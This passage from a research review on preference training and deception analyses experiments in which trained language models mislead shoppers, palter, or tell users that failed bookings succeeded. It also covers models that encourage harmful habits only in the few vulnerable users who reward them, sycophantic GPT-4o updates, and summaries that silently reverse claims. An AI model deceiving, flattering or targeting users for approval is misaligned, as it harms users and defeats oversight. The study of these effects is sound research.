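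Counting only false claims would miss part of the harm to customers, because a model can also mislead them with true statements, which is called paltering. Liang and colleagues estimated that a reply that paltered lowered the customer's payoff by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. The harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. These estimates are less reliable than the figures in the table because they depend on a language model's labels for types of misleading talk, and human raters barely agreed with one another about those labels.

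In the *RLHS* study, Liang and colleagues also tested two trained versions of Llama-3 on 200 people. One had learned from customers' immediate satisfaction, and the other from ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing how their purchases turned out.

| Average result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
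| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Payoff | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The version trained with hindsight is close to a correctness-trained model, since it had the same starting point and a reward nearer to the truth. People were almost equally satisfied with both versions at first, so the misleading answers raised their satisfaction very little. The gap was much larger among simulated customers, whose average satisfaction for Llama-2 was 0.97 with the misleading version and 0.41 with the hindsight version. The sender benefit may therefore have existed mainly in the training reward. No human shoppers used the model from before training, so only the simulated results compare the model before and after training.

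### Whether the falsehood earns the gain

A training run can make a model both more successful and less truthful without the falsehoods causing the success. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models that were already assistants, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win customers, votes and likes. Each model wrote pairs of texts: sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the texts in each pair. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the winning texts. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model throughout to stay faithful to its source.

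Each trained model competed against its earlier version, and its gain was how far its win rate rose above 50 per cent. GPT-4o measured the reader's loss by checking the pitches for deceptive selling and the statements and posts for figures that weren't in the source. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post gave 80.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The table lists each gain with the loss from the same run.

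| Model and training | Sales wins above 50% | Deceptive pitches | Social media wins above 50% | Posts with unsupported figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winners only | +0.1 points | 0.9% → 1.4% | +5.4 points | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Qwen, winners and comments | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% | +7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, winners only | +6.3 points | 2.3% → 2.4% | +2.8 points | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Llama, winners and comments | +5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% | +2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

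Qwen's posts fit the idea of a bargain, since they won more likes and contained more unsupported figures. Llama's posts also won more likes but contained fewer unsupported figures. In sales, Llama's pitches sold much better with little change in deception, while Qwen's became more deceptive and sold hardly any better. The four election runs were more uniform. Each gained between 2.4 and 4.9 points, and the share of statements with unsupported figures rose from 5.7 per cent to about 7 per cent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for Llama.

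Many of these changes are too small to support firm conclusions. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from about 23 pitches to about 27, out of 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the earlier model's pitches three times, its count ranged from 18 to 26. The baseline also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits. The untrained Qwen model's rate of unsupported figures in posts was 2.7 per cent instead of 1.7, although no audience had yet influenced it. With that audience, one training method raised the rate to 4.8 per cent and the other lowered it to 2.4.

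El and Zou tested one of the gains on human readers, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. They didn't ask whether the readers formed false beliefs about the products.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had far more human data in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They instructed 19 language models to argue for particular positions on political issues in conversations, and 76,977 British adults took part in the experiments. They measured the gain as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people who had such a conversation and a control group who didn't. To measure the loss, they used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

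In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 that they had fine-tuned only on 100,000 general conversations. These are the closest any of these studies comes to a model before RLHF, but ChatGPT had generated the conversations, so the models may have learned some habits of a preference-trained assistant by imitation. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Like RLHF, this selection favours replies with high reward, but it doesn't change the chatbot's weights.

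Selection made the models 2.32 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no significant effect on persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether inaccuracy made the model more persuasive. They told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, which increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Persuasion was instead associated with the number of checkable claims, true or false, and selection by the reward model added 1.15 of them per conversation. The most likely explanation is that the models persuaded people by supplying a lot of information and became less accurate as they supplied more.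 On Fallis and Lewis's account, the benefit has to explain why the misleading signal recurs. Here the benefit explains why the models make so many claims, but not why some of them are false.

The trade-off was larger between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI has not published the details of its post-training for either version, so nobody outside the company can attribute the difference to a particular reward.

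### Thumbs up from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tries to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give a thumbs-down when they hear about the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book. The researchers measured the model's gain by the simulated ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to judge most of the harmful behaviour. The pattern appeared in all four of their tasks and with the Gemma 2 models they tried.

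In a task modelled on therapy, only 2 per cent of the users were likely to reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. If it gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user and to nobody else, a before-and-after comparison across all users would show a rise of only two percentage points, which an auditor could easily miss. General tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

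Williams and colleagues used another model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model talked users out of booking instead. Counting only false statements would have shown an improvement.

Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

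Before the release, OpenAI had compared the update with the existing model in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. The company had measured the gain, but its only evidence of loss was its testers' unease. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on his technology blog, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Liang and colleagues tried to correct the same weakness by showing customers the outcome before asking for a rating.

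The previous release was the right baseline for deciding whether to withdraw the update, because users could have had it instead, but it was a poor baseline for honesty. OpenAI says it normally considers whether users like a response when it designs rewards, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback restored a less sycophantic model, but OpenAI published no figures showing how sycophantic that model was.

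### Starting from a finished assistant

| Study | Starting model | Measure of gain | Measure of loss | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, both papers | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, probably chat versions | Customer satisfaction | Payoff and unfounded claims | Models; people compared only the trained versions |
| El and Zou | Finished assistants | Wins against the earlier model | Deceptive pitches, unsupported figures | Models; people checked one sales gain |
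| Hackenburg and colleagues | Llama 3.1 after SFT on general chats | Change in opinion | Accuracy of claims | People for opinion, a model for accuracy |
| Williams and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant | Simulated users' ratings | False or harmful replies | Models |
| OpenAI | Post-trained GPT-4o; the previous release was the baseline | Users' response in a trial | Testers' impressions, then monitoring after release | Users and staff |

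Liang and colleagues call their starting models base models, but a sample reply generated before training opens with an offer to help and then answers the customer's question accurately. A model trained only to predict text would be unlikely to reply so neatly.

If the starting model is a finished assistant, the comparison measures the effect of one more round of training. Habits from the first round appear both before and after, so the comparison doesn't measure them. For example, Williams and colleagues found that their starting model was already highly sycophantic in a task where users asked political questions. Further training made it more so, but the comparison can't show how much of the original sycophancy came from preference training.

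These experiments may also overstate the loss caused by preference training as a whole. Earlier training may have taught the assistant to admit failure, and the new reward may partly undo that. A base model continuing a conversation with a travel agent might well write that the booking had gone through, because such conversations usually end that way. The assistant's honesty about errors would then come from its preference training, and a comparison with the base model would show a smaller loss, or none. The experiments are good evidence that rewarding approval can make an assistant less truthful than it was, but they can't establish whether preference training as a whole leaves a model less truthful than one that never had any.

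### The same results against silence and full disclosure

Gain and loss rose together most clearly in the shop and the booking task, where the truth was bad news and the customer could not check it. A model writing sales pitches is freer to choose which true things to emphasise, and Llama's sales rose with little change in deception.

In the shopping experiment, a customer with no advice who thinks each product has about a one-in-three chance of being suitable does best to buy nothing, for a payoff of 0. The simulated customers' payoff of −0.71 was far below that. The result for people is less certain, because their average of −0.16 comes from about 100 shoppers with a standard deviation of 0.87, which gives a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.33 to 0.01, which includes 0. The hindsight version, at 0.43, was clearly better than no advice.

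The most honest message is just as easy to identify there, because the chatbot only has to repeat the stock list. By that standard, the earlier model already misled some customers, since it claimed an absent feature 11.8 per cent of the time. Such claims rose by 56 percentage points measured from the earlier model's rate and by 68 measured from full disclosure, so the choice of baseline changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

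In the booking task, the choice of baseline can change whether a response counts as deceptive. Telling users that a failed booking succeeded leaves them worse informed than saying nothing would. Asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong may leave their beliefs about the booking unchanged, in which case it doesn't mislead them by the no-message baseline. It is still deceptive by Sobel's test, because the model could have reported the error.

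Only Hackenburg and colleagues, among the studies here, had a control group that received no persuasive message, and they used it to measure the model's gain. Comparing the two groups' opinions can't also measure the reader's loss, because an opinion on whether taxes should rise can't be scored as correct or incorrect. To measure the loss, they would have had to ask both groups factual questions about the issue as well.

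The reader's measured loss from sycophancy may depend on the baseline more than any other result in these studies does. If a user is already certain of something false and GPT-4o agrees, their belief may not change. That is no loss compared with getting no answer, but a correction would have given them a chance to learn the truth.

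## Whether the earlier model was honest

An experiment that starts from a finished assistant misses whatever its first round of preference training did, and the obvious remedy is to start from an SFT or base model instead. Whether that gives an honest baseline depends on what "honest" means. It could mean any of three things:

- the earlier model is *truthful*: its statements are true;
- it is *calibrated*: the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right;
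- it is *disinterested*: no part of its training rewarded it for convincing anybody.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. If it repeats a myth because the myth is common on the web, it is disinterested but not truthful. A model trained to sell a good product may be truthful without being disinterested.

A baseline for measuring sender benefit has to be a model that was not itself rewarded for convincing people. On Fallis and Lewis's account, the benefit must explain why a misleading signal recurs. If earlier training already rewarded the model for convincing people, it produced some of the model's falsehoods, and the comparison with the RLHF model subtracts them. Suppose judges accept 30 per cent of a base model's wrong answers, 45 per cent after SFT on answers that people had picked as the best, and 60 per cent after RLHF. The rise from the SFT model is 15 points,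 but people's approval may account for the full 30-point rise from the base model.

For receiver harm, calibration matters more, because a reader who can tell how much to trust an answer need not be harmed by it. Truthfulness is the least necessary property in a baseline. Even if the earlier model gets half its answers wrong, researchers can still use it to measure whether judges accept more wrong answers after training, though the comparison doesn't establish that judges accepted few before.

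A base model is disinterested almost by construction, because its training rewarded it for predicting the next token, regardless of how readers would react or whether they would be persuaded. It will still continue an advertisement in an advertiser's style, since the people who wrote its training text often did want to convince someone.

An SFT model learns to imitate its examples, including any attempts to persuade that they contain. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues trained their starting model to imitate reference solutions, which had to be correct rather than convincing. For the reading task, they trained it to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment, in which people argued before a judge. Imitating debaters teaches a model some persuasion before preference training begins.

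### Confidence that readers never see

The best evidence for the earlier model's honesty concerns calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right, for example. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped into bands by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model gets 45 of 60 answers right at 90 per cent confidence, and 24 of 40 right at 60 per cent confidence, the first band has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the overall error is 9 points.

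OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, still describe base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and say that instruction tuning (SFT on requests and replies) and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. They found no calibration figures in the documentation of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from small open models.

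The training loss explains much of the pattern. Next-token training scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, which is the log score again. Suppose answer A follows a certain kind of question 60 per cent of the time and answer B the rest. A model that gives A a probability of p scores, on average,

0.6 · ln p + 0.4 · ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.6. Preference training has no such anchor. If the reward model scores A one point above B, and β is 0.5, the ideal preference-trained model gives A a probability of 0.6e² / (0.6e² + 0.4), or 92 per cent, though A is right no more often than before.

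*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports results that fit this account. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version with SFT alone were better calibrated than one that had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

That result would make an SFT model a good baseline, but other evidence is less favourable. According to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, whichever instruction data their developers had used. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the gap between each model's top answer and its second. In OLMo-2, a model with public checkpoints from every stage,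 the gap grew at every stage, including SFT, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. SFT uses the same kind of loss as next-token training, but that loss calibrates a model to its training examples, and SFT examples probably tend to give a single answer confidently.

The chat format may also explain some of the difference between the base model and the trained model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. A comparison that tests the base model on plain text and the trained model in a chat format mixes this effect with the effect of training.

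The base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* were calibrated when they answered immediately but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Base models do seem less sensitive to wording than RLHF models. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the RLHF chat version's answers varied more across paraphrases.

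A bigger difficulty is that the base model's calibration does not protect its readers, because they do not see these probabilities. Suppose a calibrated base model gives A 60 per cent and B 40 per cent. When it generates text, it writes "The answer is A" six times in ten and "The answer is B" four times in ten, without expressing doubt in either case. Its answer is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Readers used to human writers will take the unqualified statement as a sign that somebody checked, which is McWhirter's misuse with people as the population.

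Researchers can read the base model's probabilities, though, and use them for a different baseline. For Sobel, the most honest message from a sender with imperfect evidence is an accurate report of that evidence. It is hard to find out what evidence a language model has, but on multiple-choice questions a calibrated base model's probabilities give an estimate. Researchers could show some judges the sentence "probably A, about 60 per cent" and compare their accuracy with that of judges who read the trained model's argument.

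### Falsehoods copied from people

A base model can be well calibrated to its training text without being calibrated to the truth. If four out of five web pages that raise a question repeat a popular mistake, a model minimises its loss by giving that mistake a probability of 80 per cent. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 2022, measures how far models mimic such human falsehoods. A base model that does poorly on it may be giving the answers its training rewarded.

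An earlier model can also invent evidence, as both of Wen and colleagues' models did in the reading experiment. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, and both models wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more money. The earlier model argued that publishers who stopped charging readers could spend the subscription income they would have had, which makes little sense. The trained model gave what looked like quotations from the passage, with sums in the billions of dollars, and the judge cited these statistics as a reason for agreeing.

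### Whether a base model agrees with its user

Studies disagree about whether base models are sycophantic. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist re-ran one of their tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's base models. Those models showed little or no sycophancy, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

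Yao and colleagues argue that much of the wider dispute comes from giving one name to two behaviours. This distinction can't settle the disagreement between Perez and nostalgebraist, who used the same test on different companies' models, but it helps with choosing a baseline. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. In another, they objected after the model answered.

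How firmly a model holds its answer can be measured separately from how far it is moved by a claim suggesting another answer. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces the lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a claim pushes a base model and its trained descendant by 1.5 each. If the base model's lead was 1 and the trained model's was 4, only the base model switches. Counting changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic, although the claim moved both models equally.

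Claims in the prompt had some influence on every base model, and the relative influence of different sources was much the same as in the released models. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same one of two claims had the larger effect on both the base and released models. Much of the effect came from simply mentioning an answer. Telling a base model that B was one of the options moved it about as far as an endorsement of B from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. An endorsement from a professor or the user added only about one unit of log-odds.

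By contrast, a base model is a fairly honest baseline for measuring how often models give way to objections. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and every later checkpoint gave way more often than its base did on answers held equally firmly. SFT was enough to cause this, so an SFT model is a bad baseline. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint gave way more often than any other in its family, and DPO reduced the problem.

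*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three ways. SycEval measures how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal. The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often the model sides with the user's stated view, so 50 per cent is neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice for features such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

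| Test | Model | Base | SFT | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
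| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, and the SFT models already scored at least 92 per cent as high as the preference-trained models. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. Measuring the 92 per cent from zero makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is. On the opinion test, where a neutral model scores 50, Tülu 3 was 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 after DPO, so SFT accounts for 83 per cent of the excess. Their broad conclusion still holds after this correction, at least for these small models.

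The SycEval rows seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, since the base models in them give way more than any later model. But SycEval's rebuttals were stronger than theirs, and some offered reasons and citations. Base models also change their answers when the user hasn't objected. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the assistant's first verdict on a moral question themselves and then had the user either object or make a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo 3 7B's first stage of pretraining, the model reversed the verdict 46 per cent of the time after the neutral remark alone. A test that counts every reversal as sycophancy will therefore overstate sycophancy in base models.

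Huang and Cai subtracted those reversals and still found yielding before post-training in most of the 30 lineages they followed. A lineage is the series of checkpoints that leads to one released model. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra reversals that a contrary opinion produced rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as developers began mixing instruction data into the later part of pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, the figure stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers some support for these findings from inside a model. It located components in Llama-3.1-8B that carry a suggested wrong answer forward, and they already did so in the base version. The ten strongest early components had more than twice the effect after instruction tuning.

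Averages also hide a shift in which answers a model changes under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these changes in Tülu 3 8B from other checkpoints, after allowing for answers that changed without pressure. Using the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error, while using a different model trained from the same base removed 19 per cent. Base models predicted little. Two checkpoints can therefore change their answers equally often but on different questions, misleading different users, so a before-and-after comparison should go question by question.

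### What an SFT baseline hides

An SFT model is a practical baseline because it answers questions in the expected form and differs from the preference-trained model by a single training stage. But the harm may have happened earlier, during SFT. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models with SFT and then with either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25 per cent on average, mostly during SFT. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent, again mostly during SFT.

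Li and colleagues' SFT examples were answers that had won human preference comparisons. The model was therefore learning what people approve of before any reward model was used, and an SFT baseline would include that learning in the supposedly honest starting point. Their experiment can't show how much of the damage came from learning what people approve of and how much from learning to chat, because it had no SFT run on answers that nobody had selected.

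SFT on correct answers can also reduce honesty, because it teaches the model to always give an answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark before and after several kinds of further training.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
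| Reinforcement learning, +1 if right and −1 otherwise | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| The same, but 0 for "I don't know" | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The third row also matters for comparing a preference-trained model with a correctness-trained one. This comparison is supposed to isolate the effect of rewarding approval, but if the correctness reward treats "I don't know" as a mistake, the correctness-trained model learns to guess. The preference-trained model could then look more honest than it is.

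SFT can also fail in cruder ways. Wen and colleagues' checkpoint, for example, answered B to nearly every question. Anyone who uses an SFT model as the baseline should publish its accuracy, how often it declines to answer, and where its training examples came from.

### One set of summaries under every checkpoint

The base model avoids most of these problems but is hard to test because it often doesn't do the task. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a study of summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what models generally accept, and the other contradicted it. A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases, with or without a separate disclaimer. The measure is the share of agreeable documents summarized faithfully minus the share of contrary documents summarized faithfully.

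This gap grew most at the preference stage, from 6.3 points after SFT to 26.1 after DPO in Tülu 3 8B, from 4.2 to 31.2 in Tülu 3 70B, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B. The failures also became harder to notice. On contrary documents about safety-related subjects, Tülu 3 70B silently reversed the claim in 6.2 per cent of summaries after SFT and 46.9 per cent after DPO, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent. Many of the contrary claims were false, so a reversed summary may well be true about the world, but it misleads the reader about what the document says. A test of truthfulness like TruthfulQA would not catch this.

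In their own training run, Zahraei and colleagues measured a gap of 9.7 points after SFT and 21.8 after DPO. An SFT baseline would therefore miss about 45 per cent of the final gap. They did not have base models write summaries, so some of those 9.7 points may have been present before SFT.

To include the base model, they separated writing from scoring. They sampled many summaries from the final OLMo 3 7B model, sorted them into faithful and unfaithful, and scored the same summaries under the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. For each prompt, they compared how strongly each checkpoint favoured the faithful summaries over the unfaithful ones. A base model that can't write a tidy summary can still assign a probability to one, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well it writes.

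Every OLMo 3 checkpoint favoured faithful summaries more than half the time. After post-training, the final model favoured them less often than the base model on safety-related documents, with the sharpest drop at DPO, but more often on factual and mathematical documents and on matters of opinion.

Because all the summaries came from the final model, the set excludes falsehoods that only the base model would have written. It can show whether the base model already favoured the final model's misleading summaries, but not how often the base model's own summaries would have misled people.

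The preference data seem responsible for a good part of the drop. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the pairs to mark faithful summaries of contrary documents as preferred, and re-ran only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

Other work on the OLMo 3 checkpoints points partly the other way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model's explanation of an answer helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanations remove, so an increase in accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent gives a score of 0.3. In OLMo 3, this score may rise through post-training. The two results are compatible, since a model can get better at describing its own decisions while getting worse at describing other people's documents. A base model may also score poorly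 because it explains things badly.

### No single "before"

Training stages are less separate than their names suggest. OLMo 3's pretraining included instruction data. Yang and colleagues studied models for which much of the SFT data came from leading commercial models that had already undergone preference training. The effects of training for approval could therefore have reached the SFT checkpoints through imitation, and the researchers could not trace them. If such data also go into pretraining, a recent base model is less free of those effects than an older one. In *TruthRL*, the model "before training" is already a finished assistant.

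The choice of baseline checkpoint can reverse a result. SmolLM3's SycEval score was 65.9 per cent for the base model, 24.5 per cent after a further stage of pretraining, 53.4 per cent after SFT and 48.0 per cent after preference training. The final score is therefore about 18 points better than the base model's, 23.5 points worse than the score after further pretraining and about 5 points better than the score after SFT. The SFT checkpoint is the right baseline for measuring the preference stage alone. Measuring the effect of all the training that taught the model to please people requires an earlier baseline and separate results for each stage.

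The end point of the comparison also needs to be chosen carefully. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points at the preference stage and by 11.7 points in the next stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Someone who had only the base model and the final release would probably have attributed the whole rise to RLHF.

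## How gains in ability distort the comparison

Even with the right checkpoints, a before-and-after comparison can be unfair because training usually also changes how often a model is right. Accuracy hardly changed in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but most developers train a model to make it better at something. The mistakes an improved model still makes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones it has stopped making. Judges may then accept a different share of its wrong answers even if no answer has become more persuasive.

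### One hundred questions, three verdicts

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after preference training, and its accuracy rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Judges accept only a quarter of the wrong answers that training later fixes, perhaps because many of those are careless slips. They accept half of all its other wrong answers.

| Before training | After training | Questions | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
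|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36 | none to accept | none to accept |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 6 | none to accept |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | none to accept | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| All questions | | 100 | 24 of 60 | 20 of 40 |

Three ordinary measures lead to different conclusions about whether this model has become more misleading. Its false positive rate rises from 40 to 50 per cent, which suggests that it has. Its overestimation error, here the number of accepted wrong answers per 100 questions, falls from 24 to 20, which suggests that it has become less misleading. On the both-wrong set, judges accept 18 of 36 answers both before and after RLHF, which suggests no change.

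If the question is whether the model's mistakes became more persuasive, the both-wrong set gives the correct verdict. The false positive rate rose only because training removed the mistakes that judges were best at catching. To see this in general, let b and b′ be the acceptance rates on the both-wrong set before and after training. Let f be the rate for the wrong answers that training fixed, and n the rate for the new mistakes. If training fixed a share u of the old mistakes, and new mistakes make up a share v of those that remain, the change in the false positive rate is

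(b′ − b) + u · (b − f) + v · (n − b′).

Only the first term compares mistakes on the same questions. In the example, the first and last terms are zero, so the whole rise comes from the middle term, 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

A gain in ability can also hide deception. Suppose training made the model's mistakes more convincing, so that judges accept 21 of the 36 answers in the both-wrong set instead of 18. They now accept 23 wrong answers in all, fewer than the 24 they accepted before training. Because overestimation error fell, the model doesn't meet the definition of deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues. Their lemma doesn't cover this case either, since it applies only when true value falls. The false positive rate can also fall. If judges had accepted 18 of the 24 mistakes that training fixed, instead of 6, the rate would have fallen from 60 to 57.5 per cent even though acceptance on the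 both-wrong set rose from 50 to 58 per cent.

It is hard to predict which way the mixture of mistakes will push the result. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers. The judges recognised right answers more reliably on easier questions, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. So even if training fixes easy questions first, the mistakes it removes may not be the easiest to spot.

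### Sorting questions by both outcomes

Medical statisticians meet the same problem when patients die during a trial. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, explains it with an invented drug meant to improve quality of life, which nobody can score for patients who have died.

| Share of patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
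| 20% | Live, score 900 | Live, score 700 |
| 40% | Live, score 600 | Die |
| 20% | Die | Live, score 800 |
| 20% | Die | Die |

Patients who would live either way score 200 points higher on quality of life with the drug. But survivors who took it average 700 and survivors who didn't average 750, so the drug seems to lower quality of life by 50 points. This happens because the drug keeps some very ill patients alive, and their low scores bring down the average.

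In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a remedy called principal stratification. It sorts patients by the pair of intermediate outcomes they would have, one with the treatment and one without. The treatment a patient receives can't change that pair, so a comparison within one group measures an effect of the treatment. The treatment can change which outcome occurs, so a comparison among patients sorted by that outcome has no valid causal interpretation unless the outcome is as good as random (Jiang, Yang and Ding, 2022).

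For language models, the questions correspond to the patients and preference training to the drug. A wrong answer corresponds to survival, because judges can wrongly accept an answer only if it is wrong. The both-wrong set, the questions the model gets wrong both before and after training, corresponds to the patients who would live with or without the drug. When Wen and colleagues use this set, they are doing principal stratification, though they don't call it that.

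The method is easier to apply to models than to people, because researchers can put every question to both versions of a model and see both answers. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so doctors see only one outcome and have to make assumptions. For a trial of remote care for older people, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that the care never causes a death. Even then, the survivors who received it are a mixture of people it saved and people who would have lived anyway. Researchers comparing models don't need to assume that training never turns a right answer into a wrong one, an assumption that would usually be false.

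### What the both-wrong set leaves out

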